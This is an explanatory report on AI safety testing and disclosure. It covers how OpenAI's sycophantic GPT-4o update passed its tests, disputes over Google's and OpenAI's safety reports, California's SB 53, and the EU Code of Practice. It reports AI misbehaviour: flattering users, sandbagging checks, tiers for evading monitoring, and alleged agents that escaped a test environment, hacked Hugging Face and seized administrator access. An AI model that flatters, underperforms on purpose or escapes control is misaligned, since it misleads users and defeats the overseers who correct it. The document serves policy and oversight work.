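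The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two further complaints. OpenAI had promised specialised misuse tests, such as giving a model extra training in biology to see how dangerous it could become, but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. It had also run safety tests on checkpoints that it later developed further, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

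OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required the extra training, that it followed best practice, and that it documented its methods openly.

Both accounts could be true. Automation can shorten a test of thousands of fixed questions, but it helps less with problems nobody has thought to write questions about. People find those problems by using the model for a while, and a tester with only days would probably have missed anything that took two months to emerge in GPT-4.

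### How a flawed GPT-4o passed its tests

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of the failure. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024 and had received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes separately, combines them and then evaluates the combined model.

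Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the developer's system scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers that score well. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially judged that together they had weakened the main score's influence, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

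Before the launch, the evidence looked like this:

- The model generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, which cover areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality.
- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health.
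- Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.
- No test used in launch decisions measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and OpenAI's own published rules for its models discouraged it.

OpenAI chose to trust the good scores over a few testers' vague unease. It began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

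OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. If it did so in the A/B test, a sycophantic model was more likely to pass than a balanced one, and a pass should slightly lower a reader's confidence that the model isn't sycophantic. Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 had likewise done well with voters on Chatbot Arena.

In this case OpenAI did test the version it released, but none of its tests checked for the fault. The public documents were also inadequate. OpenAI wrote system cards for "big new launches" and didn't treat this update as one. It expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce it prominently, and it gave too little detail in its release notes about what was different. An outsider relying on published test results would have had little reason to think the results no longer described the product.

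No law required OpenAI to test for sycophancy or report the update, so this wasn't a breach. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches over problems with deception, hallucination or personality, even when test metrics are good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, and planned to let volunteers try some versions early.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and what counts as a release

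Google's dispute was about the timing of its report. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", without publishing any safety results. The main events, as reported by TIME and by Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, were:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Google releases the model as "experimental" |
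| Within days | Google offers it to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions |
| April 16 | Google publishes a first model card, with only a brief section on safety tests |
| April 28 | Google adds a 17-page document with specific results and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| August 29 | Sixty UK legislators accuse Google of breaking its commitments |

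On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said there was no safety report because the release was experimental. She said Google had already run safety tests and wanted to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. She also said the company would publish a model card when it launched the production version.

This policy is hard to apply to a model that Google had just offered to hundreds of millions of people, though it would be reasonable for a trial with a few thousand volunteers. Calling the model experimental didn't make it safer for the public. If the tests were complete, Google could have published at least a summary. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reports that civil society groups saw this "novel way to release new models" as a failure to honour Google's pledges.

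In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, the legislators called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish its safety reports on a set timetable, and disclose its outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute. But it told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the March 25 release, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the decision to release it.

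Whether Google broke its word depends on the text it signed. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists 16 companies that agreed to:

- assess a model's risks before deploying it, considering outside tests "as appropriate"
- publicly report its capabilities and limitations
- provide public transparency about how they carry out the commitments, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets
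- explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments help to assess risks

The first commitment requires an assessment before deployment, which Google says it carried out. The other three, on reporting and transparency, have no deadline. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* accuses Google of violating only the spirit of the first, but of explicitly violating the last by not disclosing whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked. The second accusation is stronger, though Google could answer that the text doesn't require an explanation for each model or by any date. By the end of August, Google had confirmed the British institute's involvement and named three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

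An earlier promise is harder for Google to explain away. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, point out that Google agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were supposed to cover the safety tests and significant limitations. Given how Google advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is difficult to argue that the model fell outside that pledge. But the passages Nolan and Kahn quote don't set a deadline either, and Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate".

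Based on the available texts, Google's delay looks more like compliance in letter only than a clear breach, and no one has the authority to settle the question. OpenAI had also been late, publishing the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, the same delay as for Google's first Gemini card.

### Why GPT-4.1 had no system card

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, without a system card, though it said the new models beat some of its existing ones, particularly at programming. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said OpenAI would not publish a separate card because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model." Nolan adds that OpenAI pointed to its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which did better on many benchmarks.

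Google had argued over what counted as a full release, while OpenAI's argument was about which models needed a report. OpenAI's argument has more support in the Seoul text, which covers only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". It also makes some sense, because a weaker model adds less new danger if people can already use a stronger one.

Such a definition shifts over time, so a model that needs a report this year could come out next year without one, even though it would be just as useful to an attacker. The weaker model may also have weaker safeguards, in which case an attacker might prefer it. A comparison of abilities also doesn't measure how often a model invents facts or flatters its users, and GPT-4o's faults had nothing to do with being too capable.

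### What system cards disclosed in 2026

Some newer system cards make it clearer what the developer tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, quotes an example from Anthropic's card. Anthropic randomly selected 1,000 transcripts from its tests for dangerous abilities, covering the final model, a helpful-only version and two partly trained versions. Another AI model checked them for signs of refusal or sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and a researcher reviewed the suspicious ones. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6.

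Testing several versions lets a developer see how training changes the results. Anthropic also manually reviewed cases where a later checkpoint did much worse than an earlier one. A drop like that could mean the model had lost an ability, had learned to refuse, or was hiding what it could do. Testing only the final version would not reveal the drop.

A card can also describe how the test setup differed from the product. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic tested coding and computer use without the extra safeguards it applies in production. In that setup, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. With those safeguards, the product should refuse more often, so readers at least know in which direction the results are off.

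Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes the opposite situation, where a fix exists in only one product. Tests found that the model responded somewhat worse than before to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and that it needed improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat service, and said it was working on them in training for future models. A company that builds its own app on the model normally writes its own system prompt, so its users may not benefit from the change.

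After testing showed that its two new GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak, OpenAI likewise adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised the company for reporting this plainly but noted that the change only partly solved the problem. Adjustments like this are a good reason to test, but each one creates a new version, so readers need to know whether a published score came from before or after it.

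OpenAI has also started to report on updates that it might once have released quietly. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had no separate safety report, but in October 2026 OpenAI published one for a mid-cycle update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). That report covers jailbreaks, hallucinations, deceptive interactions with users, and mental health conversations with simulated users, among other topics. Later that month, OpenAI published *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

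### When to test again

The best reply to these criticisms is that nobody can repeat every test after every change. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, for Opus 5 on July 24 and for Opus 5.5 on September 22. Six more months of testing, as much as OpenAI gave GPT-4, would have delayed Opus 4.8 until late November, two months after Opus 5.5. Outside testers have even less time for each model because they must cover several companies. According to *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released new models in one week around the start of September.

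Compulsory full retesting could also make users less safe. OpenAI was right to change GPT-4o's system prompt on that Sunday night without weeks of tests, because waiting would have prolonged the harm. A sensible rule would let a developer make an urgent fix first and test it afterwards, or go back to a version it has already tested.

This is a strong argument against full retesting, but not against a short automated test after each change. The harder problem is deciding which changes call for more than that. California's SB 53 covers "substantially modified" versions of a model as well as new ones, and the EU Code of Practice asks developers to set trigger points for lighter tests. A retest trigger could depend on time, computing power, measured ability or access to tools:

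| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time, such as every six months | Gradual change from many small updates | Faults that appear and disappear between tests |
| Computing power used in further training | Large training runs, before anyone has to test the result | Small runs with large effects, and new tools that need no training |
| Measured change in ability | Large gains in skill, whatever their cause | Changes in how the model behaves |
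| New access to tools | Product changes that let a model do more | Retraining that leaves the tools the same |

None of these would reliably have caught the GPT-4o update. The faulty version was live for only four or five days, so a test on a random day every six months would have had a 2–3% chance of catching it. Updates to a model's personality often need far less computing power than its original training, and this one did not greatly improve the model's abilities. A tool trigger might have helped if it had covered memory, which OpenAI says made the sycophancy worse in some cases. But even a full retest would have missed the problem without a test for sycophancy, so developers also need a separate rule on what to test for.

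Tool access is probably the easiest trigger for outsiders to check, since developers usually advertise new tools. OpenAI already runs extra adversarial tests before launching what it calls "risky new product surfaces", but it decides which ones are risky.

Requiring new tests when a model's abilities change most closely tracks the risks that safety frameworks cover, but someone has to measure those abilities and decide whether they have changed enough. Google's framework requires new tests when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

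The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked whether Google had published new risk tests. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied, and later added that Google's additional safety tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along.

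That is an inference, and Google may have been right about the underlying model. If so, the score more than doubled without a new model, and a trigger based on training compute would miss that kind of change. If Google did run the additional tests, it may have kept its promise to test again while leaving the public with results for a much weaker system.

Anthropic limits its evaluation work by comparing each new model with an earlier one. Anthropic says its tests of Opus 4.8 showed that the model was no more capable than the company's most capable model. It made a similar comparison for Opus 5, but also reported no new concerning behaviour. That second finding is essential because a model can be less capable than its predecessor and still behave worse.

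Developers could also avoid an ability trigger by updating a model in small steps. Suppose a rule requires full tests whenever an update raises a model's score by more than 5% over the previous version. Ten updates of 4% each would raise the score by 48% without triggering a test, much as Irish developers could avoid an environmental assessment by keeping each project below the threshold. If the rule instead compared each update with the last fully tested version, the second update would trigger the tests.

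## California's SB 53: developers held to rules they write themselves

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules, so a company can break the law by breaking its own rules. The law also leaves each developer to decide when a changed model needs a new report.

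### What the text requires

The law covers "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. Most of its duties fall on frontier model developers who, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. It deals with "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

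A large developer must publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and security. It must also publish a transparency report before or when it launches a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report, which can be part of a system card, must include basic facts, such as the languages the model supports, and "summaries" of the developer's risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

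The seven parts of a complete testing requirement divide up as follows:

| Part | What SB 53 settles | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Thresholds for computing power and revenue | Counting the computing power, which outsiders can't check |
| Which risk to test | Catastrophic risk, as the law defines it | The level of ability that counts as dangerous |
| Which test to use | Nothing | Everything |
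| Which version to test | New and "substantially modified" models need a report | What "substantially modified" means, and which checkpoint to test |
| When to test | The report must be out by launch | How long to test before that |
| Who does the testing | The report must disclose the role of outsiders | Whether to use any |
| What to report | Summaries of assessments and results | The level of detail |

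A developer could try to comply in three sentences: "We assessed the model under our framework. It stayed below our thresholds. No outside evaluators took part." A reader couldn't tell whether the company had run one easy test or fifty hard ones. A court might decide this has too little detail to be a summary, since the California Legislature told judges to construe the law liberally and found that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". But the Legislature also wrote that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match the industry's best practice, which would help the developer's defense.

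Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later check whether a redaction was justified.

Unlike the voluntary pledges in the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute, SB 53 sets a deadline for the report, and it has no general exception for "experimental" releases. But it exempts sharing a model "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it, and a company might try to describe a public trial that way.

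### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed extra safeguards

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53.

The accusation depends on the row for High cybersecurity capability in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of such models. The danger is that a model with aims of its own could hack past the company's controls. The safeguards column sets no further condition, but the risk column beside it describes this danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

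OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had recently realised this wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. It also said that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests, that its experts agreed, and that it was confident it complied with the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

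The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. The heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" suggests that each safeguard addresses a particular risk, and the misalignment safeguards clearly address the risk that involves autonomy. But a second table suggests requiring a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any category. If the cybersecurity row also depended on autonomy, its misalignment safeguard would add little to that rule.

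Other readers mostly agreed with the Midas Project. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new framework, had concluded that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggers the safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

Even on OpenAI's reading, it matters whether the model had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust test for that. It also reports there that US government testers saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Experts guided that work, so it doesn't prove that the model could have done it alone. Still, OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but did not take the same precaution with autonomy.

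This is an alleged breach because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them. If the safeguards were compulsory, OpenAI probably didn't have them. Its own card says it monitored internal use after the fact, and that this would not have been enough for a safeguards report. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the sentence before the launch, since the law lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

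### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for California's law and the EU's reporting duties. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which means being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For every category except manipulation, it defines three tiers of increasing danger. A model in Tier 2 for loss of control can reliably evade detection by various evaluation methods. In Tier 3, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control.

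In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tier in any category. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance. It said the older Preparedness Framework, under which it had published ratings, remained the foundation of its approach, and that the new document explained how its practices met regulatory requirements.

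OpenAI promises less in the new framework than the accusation implies. Its main commitment is "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". It also says that before accepting a risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI promises to document its assessment results in a model report and to publish "details" in system cards or elsewhere, but it never expressly promises to publish the tier itself.

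Readers lost little information about cyberattacks, because Tier 3 is worded almost exactly like "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI published a Critical rating for Astra. The serious gap is loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, only related ones such as self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment, and six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. This is useful, but it doesn't tell readers how close OpenAI thinks Astra is to escaping control.

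Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what it did internally, which outsiders don't know. SB 53 requires developers to summarize the results of any assessment they carry out under their framework. If OpenAI placed Astra in a loss-of-control tier and left that out, it may have broken the law. If it decided that assigning a tier wasn't "appropriate and practicable", it probably kept to the letter of its framework while leaving the public uninformed about the risk.

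### Why companies keep two safety policies

Anthropic separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones five months before OpenAI did. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from legal requirements.

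Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, describes the legal document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against it would probably find full compliance, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with.

There are good reasons for the split. If every ambitious goal in a safety policy carried a possible $1 million penalty, lawyers would advise the company to set fewer goals. Strict promises can also distort testing. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's voluntary policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since a dangerous result could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. A legal penalty would presumably add to it.

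The main objection is that if a developer weakens its promises, the law enforces only the weaker ones. Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers couldn't quietly abandon their commitments. In February 2026 the company dropped the central promise of its voluntary policy, which was to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds.

However, SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping that promise even if the company had put it in the legal framework, because Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the change with a justification. The law does apply to the voluntary policy in one respect. It forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk from its frontier models, so a company that falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy could face a penalty.

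OpenAI's commitments also differ between the two documents. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Under the legal framework, OpenAI commits only to taking "appropriate" measures and not deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. When OpenAI (2026) announced the legal framework, it said that the Preparedness Framework included practices beyond current legal requirements.

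SB 53 makes precise promises riskier than vague ones. In August 2025, before the law existed, xAI published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding. Critics could see the conflict because xAI had published a number. A company that now puts such a number in the framework SB 53 requires, and then ignores it, risks a penalty. Promising "appropriate testing for honesty" is much less risky.

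The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended the law's lack of detailed standards, arguing that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but doesn't want the regulated companies to write them either. In American accounting, an independent board sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

### Which models the law covers

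The framework the law requires has to cover only the developer's frontier models, so its reach depends heavily on the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer operations than that.

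SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model below the threshold, however capable it is. Anthropic has published system cards for its main models, so the public may not have lost any information, but the company could lawfully stop publishing them for the smaller models. Anthropic is still subject to the law if it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold. The law's whistleblower protections also cover employees who report dangers from smaller models.

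The threshold will exempt increasingly capable models as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by three-quarters. A model that once took 2 × 10^26 operations would then take 5 × 10^25 and fall outside the law, though it would be just as dangerous. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't escape the law by splitting one long training process into smaller stages. But when a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers, the law doesn't specify whether to count the computing power spent on the larger model.

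A computing threshold lets developers work out before training whether the law will apply, whereas nobody knows in advance how capable a model will be. But outsiders can't easily check how much computing a model used. Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high, so readers may have thought the law covered models that it didn't. The Midas Project's complaints assume that OpenAI's models exceed the threshold, which is also hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI did not raise this point in its replies to Fortune.

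By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions. It must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered and whether others can verify this. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General make rules, but the final version leaves changes to the Legislature, according to FPF's *California's SB 53*.

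### What the Attorney General has done

Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty under SB 53, up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher put OpenAI's value at $730 billion. Relative to that value, the maximum fine for one violation is equivalent to about 14 cents for someone with $100,000. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex, and it has announced no action under SB 53 on either of the Midas Project's complaints.

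Attorney General Rob Bonta did sue OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a different matter. In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents. It accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

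OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those laws allow Bonta to ask for an order changing how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. The Hugging Face attack triggered no disclosure duty under SB 53, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, noted, citing Politico. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get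 round its controls is reportable without any injury, but only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Bonta's office has also announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws, Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

### OpenAI's proposed amendments

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

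These changes would address the Hugging Face attack, but the proposed monitoring duty is narrow. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems, and an attack on the developer itself might not count as a breach of a third party's security. The amendments also wouldn't specify any test or require more detail in transparency reports.

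Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established developers, but he also said the protections might be necessary even if they benefited OpenAI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage companies often could not. Most small companies would be exempt if the new duties applied only to developers with over $500 million in revenue.

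### Whether anyone checks the reports

SB 53 follows the principle of "trust but verify", which California took from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what the companies say. It calls the law a critical first step, but says California still has to settle which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be, and needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. One of the report's writers has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

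So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, every three months by default, of the risks from using their models internally. But a summary is hard to verify without the tests behind it, and the law gives the office no express power to demand those tests. Attorney General Bonta can issue subpoenas, but he says OpenAI answered his with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

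### New York and Illinois

Singer and colleagues note that New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to California's, and Constantin describes both as stronger. New York's legislature originally went further than California. Its bill, the RAISE Act, required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). A court could therefore have found a developer's precautions inadequate even if the developer had fully followed its own framework.

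Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. According to the governor, New York's version gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to assess large developers, so state officials will read these companies' filings as a regular part of their job.

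## The EU Code of Practice: a text written to prevent thin testing

SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers should test their most advanced models, how long the tests should take and what developers should send the regulator.

### How the Code relates to the AI Act

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce their "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, so the EU's rules can cover Claude models that SB 53 does not.

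The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code makes them more specific. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The rules on testing are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Alexander Zacherl, one of the drafters, keeps a full copy online as *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025).

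Signing the Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, explains that signatories can show they comply with the Act by adhering to the Code, while other developers have to show it another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list of signatories, but both still have to obey the Act.

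According to the Code's stated objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so a company that follows the Code to the letter may still have broken the law. A signatory that breaks a promise in the Code has not automatically broken the Act, either. To fine it, the Commission would have to show that it failed in one of its legal duties.

### What signatories promise about testing

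Many of the Code's provisions answer weaknesses that appeared in earlier cases:

| Weakness | What signatories promise |
|---|---|
| An easy or saturated test | "At least state-of-the-art" evaluations, plus open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour |
| Weak elicitation | Effort that matches what likely misusers could do, and the tools the product will have |
| Refusals or software bugs that lower a score | Engineers to find them, and access to the version with the fewest safeguards |
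| Too little time | Enough time to design, run and analyse the tests, for example at least 20 business days |
| Testing only in-house | Tests by independent outside evaluators |
| A bare score | A report to the regulator with methods, human baselines and sample answers |
| An outdated report | A new assessment before releasing a change that undermines the old one |

The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that model developers accept as best, and "state of the art" as going beyond that. A developer therefore can't defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use the same one.

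Appendix 3.2 also sets a demanding standard for elicitation. Signatories must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are testing. If terrorists could plausibly fine-tune a model or connect it to a search engine, the testers should do so too. Elicitation must also match the model's expected use, so a developer that plans to sell a model as an agent can't test it only as a chatbot. Signatories must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms in testing.

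The appendix doesn't mention languages, but a developer that tests only in English may not have matched what attackers can do.

Appendix 3.4 gives 20 business days, or four weeks, as an example of a testing period "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". That is much longer than the few days o3's testers reportedly had, but shorter than the two months it took for some of GPT-4's dangers to emerge. Because this is only an example, a developer could allow one week and argue that an automated test needs no more.

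### What the regulator receives

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues found that none of the three developers they examined in 2025 had published what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

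The report must also contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". A developer that ran a test five times and submitted only the best result would struggle to defend omitting the others, although the developer still decides which results are relevant.

For each relevant test, the AI Office gets at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs. These can show the kind of questions in the test, but they often miss rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to 3% of requests, five random samples will include at least one about 14% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and 100 samples would include at least one harmful answer about 95% of the time.

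The AI Office should have an unredacted report by launch, unless national security law requires redactions. A developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but only if it has sent an interim report with the reasons for release and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith.

Signatories must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computing power for the model to use when answering. If a signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

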